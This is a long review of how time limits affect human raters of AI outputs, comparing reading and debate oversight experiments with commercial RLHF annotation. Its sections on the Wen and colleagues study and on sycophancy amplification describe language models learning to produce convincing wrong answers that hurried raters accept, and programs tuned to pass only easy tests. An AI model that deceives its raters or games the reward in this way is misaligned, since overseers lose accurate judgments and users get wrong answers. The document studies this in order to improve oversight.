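# Time per item in laboratory rater studies and in commercial AI annotation

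## Rating tasks, time limits and how missed errors are counted

Raters are people who judge the outputs of AI systems, such as a chatbot's answer or a program written by a model. Published sources also call them evaluators, judges, annotators or contractors. Companies pay raters and use their judgments to train models and measure how good they are. Researchers recruit raters for experiments, some of which test how many of a model's mistakes people catch. An item is a single unit of a rater's work, such as one answer to check or one pair of answers to compare.

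Raters in both settings often work under time pressure. An experiment may close each item after a few minutes, while a company may expect a certain number of items an hour and give less work to raters who fall behind. Experiments can count missed errors precisely because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, but developers train their models on ratings from commercial annotation. Applying the experimental counts to commercial annotation requires knowing how the time pressure in the two settings compares.

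### How a rating becomes a training signal

Human judgment shapes model behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first sample outputs from a model and have raters judge them, commonly by choosing the better of two answers. They then fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings and can score any new output. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the original model so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step because nobody could pay people to judge every output the algorithm tries.

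RLHF is now only part of this late stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. When a reliable automatic check supplies the reward, a rater missing an error does no harm. Human judgment is still used elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions data-platform workers who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

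*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities in RLHF. The first is whether the output is actually correct, which typically takes experts with no time limit to establish. The second is whether an individual person, usually short of time, rates it as correct. The third is the score from the reward model, which imitates that person and has the same weaknesses. Training raises this score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the three quantities agree.

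### Why an accepted error matters more than random noise

Many rater mistakes do little damage. If a tired rater picks at random on a quarter of all items, the errors fall in both directions and, with enough labels, largely cancel. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by randomizing a share of the labels in a preference dataset and training reward models on the result. With 25% of labels random, the reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, and stayed competitive with one trained on clean labels. With 50% random, it scored 0.757. It dropped to about the level of guessing, 0.532, only when every label was random.

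If raters accept a certain kind of wrong answer because it reads fluently, or because they have no time to look up the evidence it cites, their errors all favour that kind of answer, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if a fraction *f* of ratings come from conditions that raise the probability of preferring some type of response by δ, the average preference moves by *f*δ, however many raters there are. If a fifth of the ratings carry a shift of 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured type an advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

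The last step of RLHF can enlarge this seemingly harmless shift. Under ideal optimisation, the odds of the favoured response grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% at λ = 1 and more than triple at λ = 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about distressed raters rather than hurried ones, but their algebra doesn't depend on what caused the shift. Their inputs are illustrative, and they offer a hypothesis to audit, with no measurements from real training data.

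*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general result. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its first theorem covers any bounded trait of an output, including being wrong yet convincing. When optimisation is weak, training changes how common a trait is by roughly β × Cov(trait, reward), where β is the optimisation pressure and the covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs. Training therefore makes convincing wrong answers more common if they tend to score above the other answers to the same prompt, though there is little to amplify if the starting model almost never produces them. Wen and colleagues did find that raters accepted a larger share of wrong outputs after RLHF than before it.

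Not everyone expects a large effect in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some rater inconsistencies are systematic, but records two replies. The first is that richer statistical models, with separate parameters for each rater, could absorb such patterns. The second is that the patterns may be too rare in real datasets to matter, which public data can't settle. Separate parameters work for a rater who is laxer than colleagues, because the model can compare their ratings. They work much less well if everybody is lax in the same way because everybody has the same four minutes. A developer would then need some untimed ratings, or known answers, to detect the problem.

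Such shared errors are plausible. Casper and colleagues list limited time among the causes of rating mistakes, add that pay per example rewards cutting corners, and warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), disagreement in preference data is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, which presumably also take longest to check. Errors that raters accept do reach training sets. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used a critique-writing model to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". It is unclear how many of those errors more time would have caught, since Casper and colleagues cite an experiment on summaries in which people missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

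### Limits, targets, quotas and handling times

A statement such as "raters get fifteen minutes" can mean several things:

- A **time limit** is a maximum per item. When it runs out, the item closes or the material disappears.
- A **time target** is an expected time per item. The rater can exceed it, at some cost in pay, standing or access to work.
- A **quota** is a required number of items per hour, shift or week.
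- **Handling time** is the number of minutes that a rater actually spends on an item.

Limits, targets and quotas are rules, whereas handling time measures how long people actually take. Wen and colleagues set limits of three minutes for checking an answer about a long passage and ten minutes for checking a program. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors writing critiques of code had a median handling time of about fifty minutes. The ten-minute and fifty-minute figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a maximum, the second is a typical time, and the tasks differ.

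A time target per item can be converted into a quota, and vice versa. A target of 15 minutes is 4 items an hour, or 32 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If the shift includes an hour of breaks, the same target yields 28 items, and a rater who must still complete 32 has about 13 minutes for each.

A quota fixes only the average time per item. Someone with 32 items to finish in eight hours can spend five minutes on each of 16 easy ones and have 25 minutes for each of the others. This isn't possible under a 15-minute limit per item, however quickly the rater finishes the easy ones. The two rules therefore have similar effects on ordinary items but very different effects on hard ones, where raters are most likely to miss a subtle error.

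A median handling time of fifty minutes means that half the items took at least that long, but the number of items in a shift depends on the mean, which a few very long items can pull well above the median. The times also cover more than checking, since McAleese and colleagues timed people who had to find the bugs and then write them up. Item size matters too, because 15 minutes for a pair of answers leaves at most seven and a half for each answer.

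A limit is *binding* if it stops raters before they would have stopped on their own. A ten-minute limit doesn't bind on a task that people finish in four minutes, so the length of a limit alone doesn't show whether it put raters under pressure. If handling times cluster near the limit, it probably binds. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used the full three minutes, and the programmers averaged between 540 and 558 of their 600 seconds. Both groups were paid per item, so they had a reason to finish early if they felt done. Only an experiment that lifts the limit could show how much longer they would have continued. A target may have the same effect as a binding limit if the consequences of exceeding it are serious enough.

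### Three raters, two kinds of failure

To count missed errors, a researcher needs gold labels, the answers that the study treats as correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. It is the natural measure of the danger that RLHF poses, but it is ambiguous. A rater may accept a wrong answer because they fail to see how it differs from a right one, or they may see the difference and approve generously anyway.

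Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs for errors, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats such monitoring as signal detection, names insufficient presentation time as one thing that can keep people from noticing the relevant cues. The theory supposes that every output leaves the rater with an impression of how correct it seems, and that the rater accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from right outputs and the average impression from wrong ones. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of how well judges tell AI answers from human ones, uses the standard formula, which for the checking of answers becomes

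d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted).

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A rater who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero. Response bias is the rater's general readiness to approve or reject. Its usual measure is the position of the cut-off, *c*, which is minus the average of the z values for the shares of right and wrong outputs the rater accepts. A negative *c* means the rater is lenient.

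An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. Each rater below judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Hurried rater A | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Hurried rater B | 92 | 40 | 1.66 | −0.58 |

Raters A and B both miss 40 errors in 100, twice as many as the unhurried rater. A has lost most of the ability to tell correct items from incorrect ones, while B has kept nearly all of it and has just become more willing to approve items.

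Asking for stricter standards would therefore help B much more than A. If B moved the cut-off until only 20 wrong answers got through, B would still accept about 79 of the right ones, which is nearly the unhurried result, without spending any more time. If A did the same, A would accept only 37 right answers, because A didn't have time to gather the information needed to judge them.

The two failures also affect training differently. A rater who must choose between two answers can't approve both, so uniform leniency like B's has little effect on comparisons. The closest equivalent to response bias there is a tendency to prefer whichever answer appears first. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that reward models were stable when the simulated error was a systematic miscalibration of the rating scale, which resembles B's leniency more than A's confusion.

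Neither d′ nor the false positive rate identifies which wrong answers raters accepted. If eleven raters each accept a wrong answer with a probability of 40% and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts about 25 in 100 wrong answers. If all eleven accept the same 40 convincing answers, the vote accepts all 40. The second case is the one that RLHF can amplify, and detecting it requires several people to rate the same items.

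Signal detection theory assumes that a change in response bias moves the cut-off and leaves sensitivity unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption with language models as the judges and found it only approximately true. On average d′ changed by 0.14, and the change was distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. Human raters may behave differently. Either way, the gap between 1.68 and 1.66 is too small to be meaningful, while a fall to 0.51 would be hard to attribute to a change in response bias.

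Applying laboratory results to commercial rating therefore depends on two things. The first is whether commercial and laboratory raters spend similar amounts of time on items of similar size and difficulty. The second is whether the error rates carry over, since paid raters working under a target or quota may miss different errors, or miss them for different reasons, than volunteers and freelancers working under an experimenter's time limit.

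## Time limits in reading and reasoning experiments

Researchers who set time limits for raters were often studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such an experiment needs a judge who can't settle the question alone and an experimenter who knows the answer. Long stories with multiple-choice questions easily meet both needs. Someone who has read the whole story can nearly always answer, while someone who hasn't must skim it or rely on a better-informed party. A short time limit keeps the judge from reading all of it.

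### Forty-five seconds with a long text

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) describe QuALITY, the dataset that supplied most of these stories. It has 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles that average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They wanted questions that require understanding the whole text, so they tested each one on people who had no time to read the text. A worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, first read the question and options with no time limit. The passage then appeared for 40 seconds, during which the worker could skim it or search for keywords. The worker had 5 more seconds to choose an answer after the passage disappeared.

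Workers in this timed check answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In the untimed check, workers from the same pool read a passage carefully and answered all 20 questions about it, which took roughly 50 to 60 minutes. Their answers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the gold label came from a majority vote that included their own answers. But when three new readers voted on each of 367 questions, the majority was still right on 93.5%.

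Pang and colleagues paid question writers a bonus of $1.20 for each clear question that most timed workers got wrong. This rewarded questions on which skimming fails, so the 43-point gap is not a general estimate of how much haste lowers accuracy. Accuracy in the timed check also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last under the same time limit, probably because workers found better ways to search.

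The untimed workers averaged under three minutes per question, not an hour, because they answered 20 questions on each text they read. Workers in the timed check spent about 70 seconds per question, including time to read the question and options. The two groups differed more in whether they had read the text than in how long they spent per question.

### Ninety seconds with a story and two arguments

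Oversight researchers use "debate" to mean a setup in which two parties who know the material argue for opposite answers and a judge who doesn't know it decides between them. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a minimal version of debate with questions from a draft of QuALITY. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and was supported by one to three short snippets from the story.

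The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, each choosing between two options. They had unlimited time to read the question and options. A click then started a 90-second timer and revealed the roughly 5,000-word story, together with the arguments and snippets. Clicking a snippet took the worker to its place in the story. When the timer ran out, all this material disappeared and the worker had 30 seconds to finalise an answer. Parrish and colleagues imposed the limit so that judges could not just read the story and find the answer themselves.

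The workers rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets, and the story with snippets and arguments. No worker judged the same question in more than one condition. Accuracy with the story alone was between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Snippets raised it to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Accuracy with both snippets and arguments was between 67.7% and 71.7%, so adding the arguments didn't help.

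Most workers stopped before the 90 seconds were up. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the limit constrained only a minority of workers and that more time would have done little to improve accuracy.

Both findings have other explanations. Comparing workers mixes time with skill, since a good reader may be fast and accurate while a weaker one needs longer to do as well. The pay also gave workers little reason to spend longer on an item. They received $0.15 per item plus $0.40 for a correct answer, an average of $0.41 at 65% accuracy. At 60 seconds per item, that is $24.60 an hour. At 90 seconds per item, a worker would earn only $22 an hour even with every answer correct. These figures leave out the time for reading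 the question and assume that another item is always waiting, but they show why someone might submit early while still unsure.

A better test is to change the limit itself, as Parrish and colleagues did in their pilot rounds with a separate group of 55 workers who had passed a harder screening. The limit was 60 seconds in the first round. Several workers felt they didn't have enough time to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the items in the second round. In the third round, the limit was 90 seconds for half of the items and 120 seconds for the other half.

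Accuracy hardly changed with the time limit. It rose very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds and generally fell slightly from 90 to 120. Longer limits helped most when workers saw only the story, which makes sense because they had to find the evidence without snippets pointing to it. No pilot round tested both 60 and 120 seconds, and by the third round both writers and judges had practised, so the pilots are more useful for comparing neighbouring limits than for comparing 60 with 120 seconds.

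Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may be too short, and that workers may have rushed as they did at 60 seconds. They think this is less likely, because they would then have expected the effect to vary more between workers, but they concede that the time limit makes the task more artificial than they would like.

The caveat deserves more weight than they give it. Nobody can read 5,000 words in two minutes, so readers had to skim at all three of the pilots' time limits. QuALITY's untimed readers were right more than 90% of the time, even though they chose among four options instead of two, so accuracy must start to rise at some time limit beyond the range the pilots tested. Wen and colleagues gave their readers three minutes, which is just outside that range.

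### Five minutes, set from measured times

The researchers set the time limit differently in the follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Writers added a counter-argument to each original argument, and judges answered once before seeing the counter-arguments and once after. The researchers first hired 32 freelancers for a pilot that measured how long people wanted. These judges had no time limit while they saw only arguments or snippets, and then had up to five minutes with the story.

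The researchers kept the 16 most accurate judges, whose median times were 73 seconds for the first judgment, 56 seconds for the second and 117 seconds once they could see the story. A quarter of the judgments took longer than 101 seconds in the first step and longer than 195 seconds in the last. These two figures add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per judgment to give judges enough time even on long or difficult questions. A judge could therefore spend up to ten minutes on a question.

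Arguments didn't help in this study either. On the first judgment, judges who saw the story and snippets were right on 74.8% of questions, wrong on 17.1%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments added, they were right on 72.8% and wrong on 20.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the ninety-second limit was probably not the only reason arguments failed to help in the earlier study.

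Excluding abstentions, the judges without arguments were right 81% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% in the ninety-second study. These judges had more time, but either of two other differences could explain the gap. They were the best half of a group of freelancers whom the researchers had already selected from 144 applicants, and they could decline to answer when unsure.

### Forty-five seconds for a maths solution

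OpenAI used a time limit on a task that doesn't require reading long texts. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems and asked whether people could still check its work, a property they call legibility. One version of the model was rewarded only for correct answers. Another also had to convince a much smaller model, the verifier, which was learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

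Seventy-five contractors had at most 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could not use scratch paper or a calculator. The instructions warned them that they might not have time to read everything and that "this is by design". Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every version of the model and worked for no more than four hours in total. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

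The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from the model before this training. They became slower and less accurate on solutions from the version trained only for correct answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. Training against the verifier avoided this decline. Contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds, and by the end they were as good at judging these solutions as those from the starting model. However, the model trained this way was less accurate on the problems themselves than the correctness-only version.

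It is hard to say how much of the doubling comes from the time limit. The correctness-only version wrote longer solutions, because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible. Under a fixed limit, a longer solution leaves less time for each line, so length would produce errors even if every line were clear. The experiment had no group of contractors working without a limit, which would have separated the effect of the time limit from that of the unclear text. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the contractors accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones.

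Kirchner and colleagues also trained the model to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. In an earlier pilot with a one-minute limit, 10 contractors caught fewer of these as training progressed. The researchers describe this pilot as potentially flawed. The contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, though any learning should have made them better at catching errors.

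### Designs without a clock

Researchers can withhold the text instead of limiting the judge's time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) never let judges see the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations, at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team.

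With unlimited rounds, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story. Michael and colleagues therefore charged for rounds instead of minutes. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge with well-calibrated confidence, another round is worthwhile if it should yield more than 0.05 bits of information. This is a low bar, about what it takes to move from 80% confidence to between 82% and 83%. The score counted only towards a leaderboard, since judges received the same hourly pay whatever they scored.

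Judges were right in 84% of debates and in 74% of sessions where a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. These judges had no time limit, no pay per item and only a token penalty for continuing. Some errors that look like the result of time pressure would therefore probably still occur without it.

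In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and again hid the story from the judges. They limited words instead of minutes, capping each transcript at 900 words so that judges would receive the same amount of information in every condition. In the final phase, each of the 21 judges had four weeks to answer 47 questions. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two options. The researchers report over a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments. If the hours cover all the judgments, the average was a little over nine minutes per judgment.

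Debate thus appears to help in the studies that withheld the text but not in those that limited time. The time limits may partly explain this, since following a debate takes time, but the studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared snippets with and without arguments, for judges who could search the story. Michael and colleagues compared two opposing debaters with one unreliable adviser, for judges who had no other access to the story. Debate could therefore be more useful than a single adviser without adding anything to well-chosen quotations.

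More recent rater studies have also had no visible clock. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had lawyers evaluate written work product, either by scoring it against a rubric or by choosing between two versions. The instructions allowed them to spread their participation over several periods. Some took part through their firms' pro bono practices, while a data company paid the others, typically $100 to $150 an hour, so nobody earned more by finishing an item sooner. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the researchers recruited judges with mainstream and with sceptical views to assess claims about COVID-19, so the judges' difficulty in reaching the right answer came partly from their prior beliefs rather than from a shortage of time.

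### What the limits stand in for

The table sets the main designs side by side.

| Study | Item | Length of material | Limit | Time used (median unless noted) | Participants | Stated reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, timed | One question, four options | 5,159 tokens on average | 40 seconds with the text, then 5 to answer | About 70 seconds, including reading the question (estimate) | Mechanical Turk workers, from a pool of 45 | To find questions that skimming can't answer |
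| Pang and colleagues, untimed | 20 questions on one text | 5,159 tokens on average | None | 50–60 minutes for all 20 (estimate) | Same pool | No limit, to check that each question has one clear answer |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | One question, two options | About 5,000 words, plus any snippets and arguments | 90 seconds, then 30 to finalise | 54–69 seconds | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | To stop judges from simply reading the passage |
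| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | One judgment, two per question | Similar stories, plus snippets and any arguments | 5 minutes | 56–117 seconds (pilot) | 16 freelancers | To leave adequate time for the arguments and snippets |
| Kirchner and colleagues | One maths solution | One worked solution | 45 seconds | Mean varied with the version of the model | 75 contractors | To measure legibility under time pressure |
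| Michael and colleagues | One debate or advice session | About 1,000 words | None, but a small penalty per extra round | Judge chose when to stop | 19 students and researchers | Penalty reflects a non-expert's limited time and attention |
| Khan and colleagues | One debate or advice transcript | At most 900 words | Word limit | About 9 minutes (mean, from totals) | 21 contractors | Word limit equalises the information judges receive |

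None of these studies justifies its limit by the time that commercial raters get. In the debate experiments, a short limit or a hidden text creates a gap in knowledge between the judge and the party giving advice, to simulate a future in which models have information that their supervisors can't check. The timed check in QuALITY identified questions on which such a gap would matter, and both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues drew on the half of the dataset that most timed workers got wrong. The maths study is a partial exception, because its limit is part of the definition of what it measured. But the limit probably served a similar purpose, since most adults can check grade-school arithmetic if they have long enough, and if everybody passed, the test couldn't show which solutions are easier to follow.

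Michael and colleagues come closest to modelling commercial rating. They designed their single adviser as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person must judge a model that may be misleading them. The setup resembles RLHF in the adviser's dishonesty, but they did not base session length on annotation work.

A time limit meant to simulate a judge's lack of knowledge only has to be short enough that the judge can't work out the answer unaided. Sixty and ninety seconds are both short enough for a 5,000-word story, which may be why the pilots found so little difference between them. The design didn't depend on whether a working rater would have ninety seconds or twenty minutes for the same story.

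Khan and colleagues' judges had unlimited time but could not open the story to check a claim, while the Mechanical Turk workers could search the story, but only briefly. A commercial rater who is behind on a quota, and who could look up a cited source given a few more minutes, is in much the same position as the Mechanical Turk workers. The time-limited experiments are therefore the closer model of hurried annotation, even though their time limits were set for another purpose.

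## The RLHF study with three-minute and ten-minute limits

Most of the experiments with stories and debates did not use models trained on human approval. Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF, then asked people with a few minutes per item to judge outputs from before and after the training. The raters accepted far more wrong outputs from the trained models. The time limits applied when raters tested the finished models, and none of the resulting verdicts went into the training, so the study does not measure how hurried annotation affects a model trained on it.

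The study dates from September 2024 and used Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Both models have about seven billion parameters, so the percentages below describe models that were small even then.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

For the reading task, the researchers cut each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. A rater then saw the question, both options, the model's argument and the passage of about 5,000 tokens, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. The rater had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run test cases. A program counted as correct only if it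 passed every APPS test for its problem.

The 35 readers came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The 10 programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. The researchers had first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and given each of them ten trial items. They dropped 10 readers for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and 10 programmers for cheating or carelessness.

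Raters rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the output.

The researchers sampled 250 questions per dataset. The versions from before and after RLHF both answered 100 of these correctly and both answered another 100 incorrectly. The false positive rates come only from questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each comparison, so harder questions can't account for the increase. No rater saw the same question twice, and raters didn't know which version had produced an output.

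The reading model went through RLHF in two separate runs, one with a reward model built for this task and one with a general reward model trained on votes on chatbot answers. The programming model's reward came from automatic tests.

| Task and training reward | Raters' overall error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
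| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, test-based reward | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Before RLHF, readers were wrong on 41% to 43% of questions, only a little better than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two options. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models were hardly more often correct. This is clearest for the general reward, where *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can produce large changes in behaviour, compares a 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. Approvals consist of accepted wrong answers and accepted right ones, while errors consist of accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Combining the approval, correctness and error rates therefore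 shows that, as a share of all outputs, accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points and accepted right answers by 0.1. For programming, the corresponding rises are about 14 points and zero if correctness was unchanged.

This pattern points to a loss of sensitivity. Raters who had merely become more lenient would have let through more right answers too.

The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, the last from only ten programmers. Readers also became more likely to accept wrong answers with 100% confidence, while the programmers' extra mistakes were mostly made with 75% confidence.

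### How tight the limits were

Readers used the full three minutes on average, both before and after RLHF. Almost all of them must have reached the limit, so it almost certainly constrained how long they took.

Their pay makes this more convincing. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. Someone who guessed immediately would have averaged $2.25 per question, and someone who was right 59% of the time about $2.39, so readers gained about 14 cents from three minutes of work. Most of them still used the full three minutes, presumably because they wanted to get the answer right, or to stay on the job, and hadn't settled the question when time ran out.

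The programmers averaged 540 of their 600 seconds on programs from before RLHF and 558 seconds on those from after it, so some may have finished early. If early finishers took five minutes on average, about one in five judgments ended early for the pre-RLHF programs and one in seven for the post-RLHF programs. The programmers also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the post-RLHF programs. Their error rate rose even though they were working harder, so a simple loss of interest does not explain the rise.

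The pay scheme could have led programmers to approve programs they hadn't finished checking. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and an "unsure" earned $2. A programmer with no idea whether the program worked would average $5 by guessing with full confidence, against $2 for answering "unsure". If the program had passed a few tests when time ran out, the obvious guess was that it worked. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

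Wen and colleagues call their limits "decent yet not redundant". Raters used nearly all the time they had, which supports "not redundant". Judging whether the limits were decent would require knowing how many more errors raters would have caught with one more minute, but no group had more time. The researchers list the range of human ability as something for later work to vary.

### Where the limits came from

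The paper cites two precedents for the three-minute limit. One is the two-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues, but they allowed five minutes per judgment after timing their judges in a pilot. Their judges spent some of that time reading arguments for both sides, whereas Wen's readers had only one argument to consider. A shorter limit might therefore be a reasonable adaptation, although the paper doesn't argue this.

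The other precedent is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side, continues the conversation if they like, and then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The description doesn't mention a timer. Wen and colleagues suggest that such users spend very little time, giving one minute as an example, but don't say how they arrived at that figure.

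The paper cites *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016) for its ten-minute limit. That study examined whether programmers debug better with a tool that ranks parts of a program by how likely they are to contain the fault. Debugging differs from checking because someone debugging already knows the program is faulty and is trying to locate the fault, while a rater has to decide whether there is one at all. A rater who finds nothing after ten minutes has to choose between searching further and approving the program.

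None of the three precedents describes commercial annotation. Parrish and colleagues paid freelancers to take part in an experiment, the debugging study observed programmers working on known faults, and Arena visitors compare chatbots for free. Arena comes closest to real training data because developers train on its votes, but its visitors have no employer or quota. So the three-minute and ten-minute limits may resemble the times that paid raters get, but the researchers did not derive them from those times.

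### The labels used for training

The study did not use the verdicts raters gave under these limits to train the models. The training rewards came from other people's judgments or from automatic tests, and time affected each differently.

Both rewards were trained on judgments made without the three-minute limit. The task-specific reading reward was trained on untimed judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments. The general reward was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors were not timed, though they may well have been quick.

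The programming reward is the one most directly connected to hurried work. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to learn how their raters checked programs. The raters relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average and avoiding difficult inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in APPS, the ones that most programs from the starting model could pass. The other 32 or so tests did not affect the reward.

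The paper doesn't state whether the pilot had a time limit, so it is unclear whether the reward reflects what people do in a hurry or a habit they keep even when they have time. The reward matches the verdicts of the timed raters in the main experiment fairly well. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between a rater and actual correctness.

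In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reading reward model received the passage as input. The models could therefore reward an argument about a story for sounding right but could not check it against the story. An appendix in the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

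The model being trained also had little information, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the cut versions, it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such stories can rarely earn a reward by answering correctly, so it learns to give convincing answers.

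Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. With the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study, where accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

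The missing text alone does not explain why accuracy fell at higher rewards. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again while keeping the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not separate the effects of the model and the prompts.

They also did not repeat the human study, the task-specific run or the programming run. On programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading result, which is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Readers with three minutes did still accept about two-thirds of the wrong answers these particular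 models gave.

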